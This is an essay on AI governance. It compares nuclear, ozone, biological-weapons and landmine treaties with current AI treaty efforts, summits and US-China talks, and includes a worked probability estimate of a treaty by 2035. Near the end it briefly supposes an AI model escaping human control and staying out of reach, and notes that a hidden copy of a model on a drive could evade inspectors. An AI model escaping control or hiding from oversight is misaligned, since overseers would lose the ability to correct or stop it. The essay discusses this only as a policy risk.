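Governments have often agreed on binding limits after a vague first declaration. Treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons and landmines all followed weaker steps. But these treaties give less reason to expect leading powers to restrain themselves. The nuclear treaty let the leading powers keep their bombs, the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and the United States, China and Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty. The leading producers accepted costly limits and largely kept to them only on ozone. AI has two treaty efforts. A Council of Europe convention is not yet in force, and talks on autonomous weapons produced no promise of binding rules in November 2026.

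| Danger | Earlier steps | Who led | Treaty | Leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Baruch Plan, 1946; atomic energy agency, 1957; UN resolution, 1961 | Ireland, then the United States and Soviet Union | 1968, in force 1970 | Both superpowers joined; China and France only in 1992 |
| Ozone loss | UN action plan, 1977; Vienna Convention, 1985 | United States, Canada and Nordic countries | 1987, in force 1989 | Joined; China in 1991 |
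| Biological weapons | Ban on use in war, 1925; US renunciation, 1969 | Britain, then the superpowers | 1972, in force 1975 | Both superpowers joined; China in 1984 |
| Landmines | Partial restrictions, 1980 and 1996; Ottawa Declaration, 1996 | Canada, Norway, Austria and campaign groups | 1997, in force 1999 | United States, China and Russia stayed out |

### Nuclear weapons

The first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. It would have broad rights to inspect, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United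 States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying their bombs first and settling inspections afterwards. Each plan favoured its proposer. The American plan would have stopped the Soviet bomb project while the United States was still armed, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

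Later proposals were less ambitious. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. It spread civilian nuclear technology and checked that recipient countries did not divert material to weapons. It did not limit any country's arsenal, but it gave governments inspectors and accounting methods a decade before a treaty relied on them.

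The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons predates the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Ireland raised it in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unanimously in 1961. The crisis had less to do with the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty than people often assume. The superpowers' shared fear of new nuclear states probably mattered at least as much, especially after China's first test in 1964. The crisis had a more direct effect on the Washington–Moscow hotline and the partial test ban of 1963, though talks on a test ban had also begun in 1958. It therefore mainly helped proposals that diplomats were already discussing, which is an argument for drafting AI treaties before there is political demand for them.

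Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all built bombs, and North Korea built them after leaving the treaty. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies not to build their own.

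This is a good precedent for a US-China agreement to stop everyone else from building the most dangerous AI, but a poor one for an agreement to stop building it themselves.

### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. Countries began negotiating a treaty under the UN Environment Programme in 1981, but by 1985 they had agreed only on the Vienna Convention, which required cooperation on research and no cuts in CFCs. The Americans and their partners wanted other countries to ban CFC sprays too, while the Europeans preferred a cap on production capacity. The delegates could not agree, so they passed a separate resolution to continue negotiations on CFCs and aim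 for a protocol in 1987.

British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, as planned, and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed to this before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

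DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected to sell its customers substitutes, and American manufacturers feared that a purely national law would not bind their foreign rivals. Anthropic has made a similar point about competitors, but unlike DuPont, an AI developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell instead.

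Several features of the Montreal Protocol would suit an AI treaty. The parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list, and the result binds those who voted against it. Parties to an AI treaty could adjust a compute threshold in the same way. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, which gives them a reason to join. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, and China and India joined within two years. That is encouraging for a bargain in which countries accept AI limits in return for access.

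Checking compliance was also easier than it would be for AI. Countries report their own figures, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Biological weapons

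The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. Britain proposed a full ban in 1968, separating biological from chemical weapons because it thought biological weapons would be easier to ban. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme the next year, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States.

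The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly worked on weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

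The Biological Weapons Convention has broad participation and sets binding limits, but the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections because it had already decided that it did not need the weapons. Neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without AI, so a ban that nobody could verify would be much more dangerous for whichever of them complied.

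### Landmines

The usual forum for rules on landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and works by consensus. Its members tightened their restrictions in May 1996 but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa where about 50 governments declared that they wanted a ban. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

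At the final talks on a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, held in Oslo in 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

The Mine Ban Treaty changed the behaviour even of some countries that did not join. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States has laid very few since 1991, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty, which shows that even a well-established ban can lose members when a threat is close.

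Countries could copy this method for AI if the United States refused to negotiate, but they would get less from it. The treaty's members owned millions of mines and could destroy them. Members of an AI treaty without the United States and China would own few of the models they wanted to limit. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 has a similar weakness, since no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

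### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A binding AI treaty already exists on paper. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan.

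Countries that join the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to assess and reduce risks, and people must be able to contest decisions that rely substantially on AI. A country has to assess whether a use of AI needs a moratorium or ban only if it already considers that use incompatible with these principles.

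Governments have more freedom with other private companies, and can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this part of the text as unclear, and describes the problem as especially serious because private companies play such a large role in AI.

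The convention's exemptions exclude most of what treaty advocates care about. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train an extremely dangerous model without being covered by the convention. It is hard to say whether the convention would have covered the Hugging Face breach, because somebody would have to show that breaking into a company's systems threatened human rights.

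Despite the research exemption, countries still have to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about serious risks that arise in research. This could develop into a stricter duty to report incidents, since the preamble allows for "further instruments" and the parties are to consider additions when they meet. Each country appoints its own independent overseers and reports to the other parties within two years. Foreign inspectors cannot visit, and the articles on follow-up and oversight contain no penalty.

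By 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch database, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. The United States signed under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify under his successor.

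The delay is discouraging because the convention is so mild. Once in force, it would be binding but would do almost nothing about frontier AI, so legal force alone is a poor measure of progress.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have come closer to a prohibition. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the same convention that failed to ban landmines. The convention now has 128 parties and still works by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding principles. An expert group finished its report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report is a sufficient basis for negotiating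 a treaty, though it understates the group's progress.

The parties held a review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* found clear support for binding rules.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other governments had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by 3:30. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an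 instrument" and left open whether it would be binding.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and blames Russia and the United States for the weak result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from the two countries. But Løvold's account of the last night describes Russian objections in much more detail than American ones, so it is hard to tell whether the United States would have blocked the text alone.

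Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Her praise is reasonable, because the parties now have a date and an instrument to draft. But they had spent more than twelve years on the subject, and any one of them can still stop the instrument from becoming law.

By Washington's account, Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI two days earlier, but this evidently did not make the United States keen to negotiate a law with other countries. Løvold expects the governments that want a treaty to look for another forum, as Canada did with landmines. They could probably get a treaty through the General Assembly, which decides by vote. But armies have found drones far more useful than landmines, so countries outside the treaty would have less reason to follow its rules.

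### What the precedents can and cannot show

In two of the four older cases, the United States had restricted itself before the treaty. It banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol and gave up biological weapons three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. It then wanted other countries to accept the same restrictions. This supports the case for passing national AI laws first, as some campaigners want, but a country that restricts itself may still refuse to join a treaty. The United States stopped exporting landmines in 1992 and then refused to join the ban on them.

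Governments also succeeded with aims narrower than those first proposed. They gave up on international ownership of atomic energy and concentrated on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and they banned biological weapons without waiting for an agreement on chemical ones. A treaty on one dangerous kind of AI research or use might have a better chance than a treaty on AI as a whole.

A visible danger helped in most of these cases, but it was not always sudden. Landmines had been injuring people for decades before campaigners drew wide attention to the victims. The ban on biological weapons came without a shock comparable to the Cuban missile crisis or the discovery of the ozone hole.

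All four cases appear here partly because they ended in treaties, so they don't show how often such efforts succeed, and a different selection could make the record look better or worse. The effort to ban human cloning, for example, never produced a global treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a more encouraging precedent for AI, because the United States, China and Russia all joined it and it has real inspections, although negotiators needed more than a decade to write it.

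The older treaties also took years to enter into force. Counting from the first proposal or the start of formal work, it took about twelve years for nuclear weapons, eight for ozone and seven for biological weapons. At the same pace, if governments began work on an AI treaty in 2027, it would enter into force between 2034 and 2039. The landmine treaty took less than three years from the Ottawa Declaration, but its negotiators saved time by going ahead without the most powerful countries.

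AI differs from all these technologies in how much its owners expect to gain from it. Nuclear weapons were at least as important to national power, and the leading states kept theirs. CFCs were useful but replaceable. No government has yet agreed to give up a technology it expected would strengthen its economy, science and armed forces.

### Have weak declarations predicted failure?

Many successful treaties started with nonbinding texts. In 1963 the General Assembly called on countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the superpowers accepted this as law in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Also in 1963, five Latin American presidents declared that they wanted a region free of nuclear weapons, and they had a treaty by 1967. The Ottawa Declaration led to the landmine ban in fourteen months.

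Other declarations never became treaties. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit adopted non-binding principles on forests because they could not agree on a convention, and they still don't have one. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings in 2001, but the General Assembly settled for a declaration in 2005, which passed by only 84 votes to 34. Efforts that began with strong support have also failed, including the Baruch Plan, which failed within a year of a unanimous resolution.

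The weakness of a declaration is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of whether a treaty will follow. It seems to matter more whether the declaration names what governments want to prohibit and whether somebody has the job of turning it into law. The Ottawa Declaration named anti-personnel mines, and Axworthy set the deadline. The Vienna Convention on ozone was weak, but the resolution passed with it named CFCs and a target year. Governments settled for the forest and cloning texts, by contrast, after failing to agree on a treaty. These examples can't establish a rule, because there are too few of them and their outcomes were known before they were compared.

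None of the four AI summit declarations specifies a limit or calls for negotiations on one. The Call for Control proposes an institution but does not assign anyone to create it. The nearest equivalent to the ozone resolution was the Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds, which had both a subject and a deadline, but governments missed the deadline.

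## Does the summits' retreat from safety count against binding limits, or only against summits?

The summits' retreat from safety counts mainly against summits. It also makes a treaty, especially a universal one, somewhat less likely, because the governments that dropped safety from the declarations would have to negotiate the limits. But the best evidence against a treaty comes from outside the summits, in the American government's rejection of global AI rules. The retreat is a poor guide to what the United States and China might agree between themselves. Limits could come too late to stop the AI systems that made them necessary, whichever route governments take.

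### The case against treaties

An AI treaty would need the consent of the governments that attended the summits. At Bletchley they agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration they signed in New Delhi doesn't contain the word "risk". They could have kept the word without taking on any obligation, since none of the declarations required anyone to act. A government that won't sign a non-binding statement about AI's dangers seems unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

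Anda Bologa of CEPA wrote after New Delhi that the world of Bletchley "has vanished". She expects the countries that bring concrete offers, such as computing power, training and finance, to shape future summits. If she is right, a government that goes to Geneva with a proposal for limits will have little to bargain with. Chatham House saw political interest in global cooperation on AI declining as competition between the United States and China grew. Neither concluded that binding limits were impossible, and Bologa was writing mostly about Europe's economic position, but their evidence supports the pessimistic reading that the summits' retreat from safety counts against binding limits.

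Language about catastrophe commits a government to little, but once a government has agreed that a catastrophe is possible, critics can ask what it is doing about it. If governments dropped the language to avoid that question, the omission is a bad sign for a treaty, but it means less if the host simply removed whatever an important guest might dislike. There is some evidence for the first explanation in the case of Paris. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, says the American delegation objected specifically to references to existential risk, as the Times also reported.

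The United States also raises its objection in other forums. President Trump attacked international oversight at the UN in September 2026. On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A better-designed summit would not remove that objection. Even the Oxford memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the main source of ideas for redesigning the summits, names sustained political will as the primary challenge, ahead of the choice between flexible and formal structures.

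### The case against summits only

France hosted both Paris meetings under the same president and produced two opposite texts, so the subject of a declaration evidently depends heavily on what the host wants at the time.

The signatures support the same conclusion. Nine countries that signed at both Bletchley and New Delhi were also on the list that the President of Finland published with the Call for Control in September 2026: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The text they signed in New Delhi in February did not mention risk. Seven months later they asked for an international institution to respond when models cross capability thresholds. Some of them may have changed their minds because of the Hugging Face breach, which happened in between. Either way, the New Delhi text was a poor guide to what they would sign in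 September.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* anticipated the problem a month before the first Paris summit. It credits part of the early success to hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might lack, and warns that a host that sets the agenda alone may serve only its own national interests. Chatham House similarly complained that the New Delhi summit was too crowded a platform with too many agendas. On this view, the retreat resulted from the summits' format and would probably have happened even if many governments had privately wanted limits.

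The need for consensus had the same effect. Nobody had a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the lack of one doesn't mean that negotiations failed. But governments could have given their delegates a mandate at any of the four summits and never did, which is some evidence against the prospects for binding limits.

People who blame the format usually want smaller talks. Chatham House expects expert or regional gatherings to produce solutions that larger meetings adopt later, an approach it calls "splintering to scale". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case in a RUSI commentary after the Paris summit. This has some precedent, since the superpowers settled much of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties between themselves. But a large group of countries produced the landmine treaty without the superpowers.

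Treaty advocates do not all agree on this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start with talks between the United States and China, while the Future of Life Institute still describes the summits as "key opportunities for AI governance" and cites the International AI Safety Report as one of their results. The summits deserve credit for the report, but anyone who counts Bletchley as progress towards a treaty also has to count New Delhi as a setback.

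The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the mood had shifted since Bletchley and would shift again. It did shift again for many governments, but the narrower texts of autumn 2026 did not gain the support of the United States or China, so the summits' format cannot be the only obstacle.

### How much should the retreat change an estimate?

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how to weigh the retreat against the calls of autumn 2026. Here, "a treaty is coming" means that the United States and China will both accept binding limits on frontier AI by 2035, and its starting probability is 10%.

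Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, with a treaty coming in 100 of them. Suppose that the summits retreat from safety in 60% of the treaty worlds and 90% of the others. The retreat then happens in 60 treaty worlds and 810 others, so seeing it lowers the chance of a treaty from 10% to 60 in 870, or about 7%.

Now suppose that calls like those of autumn 2026 are twice as likely where a treaty is coming, for instance 40% against 20%. They happen in 24 of the 60 treaty worlds and 162 of the 810 others. The chance of a treaty is now 24 in 186, or about 13%. The same calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

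(10 ÷ 90) × (60 ÷ 90) × 2 = 0.148, which is a probability of about 13%

The final figure is above the starting one because the calls doubled the odds, while the retreat had cut them by only a third.

Only the ratio between 60% and 90% matters, so 20% and 30% would have given the same answer. The retreat has a modest effect because the example treats it as likely with or without a treaty. A summit series that kept safety at its centre would have been far more surprising. That would have happened in 40 treaty worlds and 90 others, raising the chance of a treaty to about 31%.

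The inputs differ from row to row in the table. The second row is for a reader who thinks the retreat showed what governments want, and the third is for one who thinks it showed how summits work.

| Inputs | Starting chance | Chance of the retreat, with and without a treaty coming | Calls more likely if a treaty is coming? | After the retreat | After the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 60%, 90% | Twice as likely | 7% | 13% |
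| Governments' wishes | 10% | 30%, 90% | No | 4% | 4% |
| Summit format | 10% | 85%, 90% | Three times as likely | 9% | 24% |
| Low start | 2% | 60%, 90% | Twice as likely | 1% | 3% |
| High start | 30% | 60%, 90% | Twice as likely | 22% | 36% |

People who read the retreat as evidence against a treaty assume that governments moving toward one would rarely stop mentioning the danger. They can also discount the autumn calls, since countries without frontier AI companies might call for control whether or not a treaty was likely. Those who blame the summits assume that France and India would have changed the subject whatever other governments privately wanted. They give the autumn calls more weight, because a proposal for an institution that can "enable verification" is the sort of step they would expect before a treaty.

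Each side seems to be right about one of the two events. The summits' retreat from safety should not change the estimate much, because the hosts' interests explain most of it. But the autumn calls are weak evidence about a treaty that has to include the United States and China, because they lack American and Chinese signatures. Combining the third row's view of the retreat with the second row's view of the calls gives an estimate of about 9%, almost the same as the starting estimate.

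The starting figure therefore matters more than anything that happened at the summits. It depends on questions the summits did not address, such as how likely a frightening incident is and whether the next American president will want a deal.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. The retreats in Paris and New Delhi were not independent, because the American change of government affected both. Treating them as separate retreats with the same odds would lower the estimate to about 5% before accounting for the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Both calls followed the same breach, and doubling the odds for each would raise the final figure from 13% to 23%. Someone who started at 10% partly because Trump rejects global rules would also be double-counting if they lowered that estimate because his government refused to sign in Paris.

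### Four routes to binding limits

A single figure also hides the differences between the ways in which limits could come about. Some of them barely depend on summits.

| Route | Who has to agree first | Effect of the record since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Nearly all governments, including both powers | Much less likely to come first |
| US-China deal | Two governments | Slightly more likely, though not because of the summits |
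| Middle-power coalition using market access | A few dozen governments with large combined markets | More likely since September 2026 |
| National laws first | One legislature at a time | Hardly changed by the summits |

#### A universal treaty

The summits are most relevant to a universal treaty, because they were the closest thing to a trial run for one, and wide participation came with texts that required nothing of signatories. Tanner and colleagues report that governments preferred capacity-building to safety in the UN's consultations before the Geneva dialogue. If treaty negotiations included every country from the start, they would probably spend years on access to AI before reaching limits.

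Universal membership could still be useful once a smaller group had agreed on limits. Other countries could then join in return for access, which would leave developers fewer places to move to avoid the limits. Chatham House recommends this order, but warns that small groups can reproduce the inequalities of power that have often obstructed AI governance.

#### A deal between the United States and China

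In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The understanding on military AI followed in November. None of this limits what a developer may build, but it is more than the two governments achieved together at any AI summit after Bletchley.

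Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public the same week his officials were discussing them with China. That weakens the case against treaties a little, since much of that case rests on what American officials say at large meetings.

China also seems willing to deal with Washington alone, despite its ambassador's complaint about exclusive "small circles". Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and EconoTimes reports that in Shenzhen he asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

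Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the United States and China could start modestly, by sharing ways to secure models while they went on competing. Both have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group does, so both would lose if such groups took over powerful models. That might lead to common standards, but a cap on training would be a much larger concession, because it would restrain the two governments' own companies instead of a shared enemy.

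The relationship might not last long enough to produce binding limits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to it. According to AsiaOne, the future of the tariff truce seems to depend on the leaders' meeting in Miami in December. Either side could easily suspend talks on AI limits in a trade dispute.

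#### A coalition that uses its markets

A coalition of middle powers looked improbable after Paris. In their RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet still saw potential for an "AI risk management bloc" of Britain and the European Union, though they admitted that the two could not solve international AI governance alone. The idea became more realistic in autumn 2026. The Oxford memo had listed 16 likely members of a core group on advanced AI. Eight of them signed the Call for Control when it opened, counting the European Commission's signature as the EU's. France, Japan and the United Kingdom have since signed the Paris Call.

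The Call for Control has had some follow-up too. Norway, which helped launch it, will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Nordic-Baltic group is the kind of small regional forum that Chatham House had in mind.

Such a coalition would get its power from threatening to shut developers out of its markets, but its members also depend on those developers. The Nordic and Baltic ministers who heard Norway's plan also adopted a statement about relying too heavily on a few digital providers, and a government that relies on so few hurts its own businesses when it excludes one. By Bologa's figures, only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, so exclusion would have hurt Europe less then than it will once AI is widely used,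 but it would also have hurt the developers less.

Bologa also warns that few countries are rushing to copy the EU's AI Act, unlike earlier European rules on digital technology. A coalition therefore cannot assume that other countries will adopt its rules. Control over market access also gives it no leverage over a model that a company keeps for its own research.

#### National laws first

The summits provide little evidence about the prospects for national laws, which don't need foreign governments' consent. Legislators in California, New York and the EU passed disclosure rules while the summit declarations were getting weaker, although those rules are still much weaker than binding limits.

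Which country passes a law matters more on this route than how many do. A British ban would bind very few frontier developers, whereas a federal American licensing law would cover most of the world's leading ones. American companies would object that China would use the delay to catch up, and only an agreement with China could fully answer that objection.

These routes can support each other. An American law could supply the terms for a deal with China, and a coalition could then close its markets to developers from anywhere else. The summits' retreat does little damage to this sequence because the universal treaty comes last, though each step takes time.

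### If the limits come too late

The worked example gives a 13% chance of a treaty by 2035, but that treaty could come too late. If half of the possible treaties came after the systems they should have prevented, the chance of a treaty in time would be about 6%. Chatham House raised this problem in February 2026, when it warned that supporters of AI governance might not have time to build it before a global AI crisis, which could be anything from contained malware to a biological weapon.

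A limit on training that is adopted late does not restrict models that already exist. The parties would also have to control who holds copies of those models and where they run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors who could find 100,000 chips would have little chance of finding that drive. They could still watch the large data centres, and a hidden copy without many chips would run much more slowly and could do less.

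Waiting until one country has superintelligence would also change what a treaty does. A cap agreed before then would hold every country to the same limit, but a cap agreed afterwards would protect that country's lead. Most countries accepted a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China might not accept a permanent American monopoly on superintelligence, and an American president who had one would have less reason to give it up. A late treaty would therefore most likely only stop additional countries from building such systems, which would do little for people who fear the first one.

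If people had already lost control of a system, a treaty would help even less. A promise by states and companies to stop training new models would not bind a system that nobody can direct. Governments would need ways to warn each other, cut off computing power and repair the damage. In that situation, the channel between Washington and Beijing could matter more than a cap.

The value of a late limit depends partly on how danger grows. If each generation of models is somewhat more dangerous than the last, stopping at the fifth is much better than stopping at the eighth, and a treaty that misses its first target can still prevent the worst outcome. If a single model could escape control and stay out of reach, a treaty a month later would be nearly useless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears something close to the second case, which is why it wants to halt development well before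 anyone knows which model could escape. People who expect danger to grow gradually can wait for better evidence with less risk.

One possible strategy is to wait for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that only a serious AI crisis may bring about fast and binding cooperation. It draws on the 2008 financial crash and the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, and stresses how much the response depended on existing institutions and technical experts. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a major incident could make agreements possible that looked impossible in 2025. But the incident would have to be bad enough to frighten both Trump and Xi and mild enough to leave them able to act. The Hugging Face breach was mild enough for them to act, but it led only to a hotline.

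Governments that expected to act in a crisis could shorten the delay by preparing beforehand. They could agree on how to count training computation, train inspectors and keep a draft text ready. The law of treaties also lets states apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for enough ratifications. Countries applied the GATT, the main agreement on world trade, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The United States and China could apply a cap in the same way from the day they signed it, if American law allowed the president to do so before the Senate voted.
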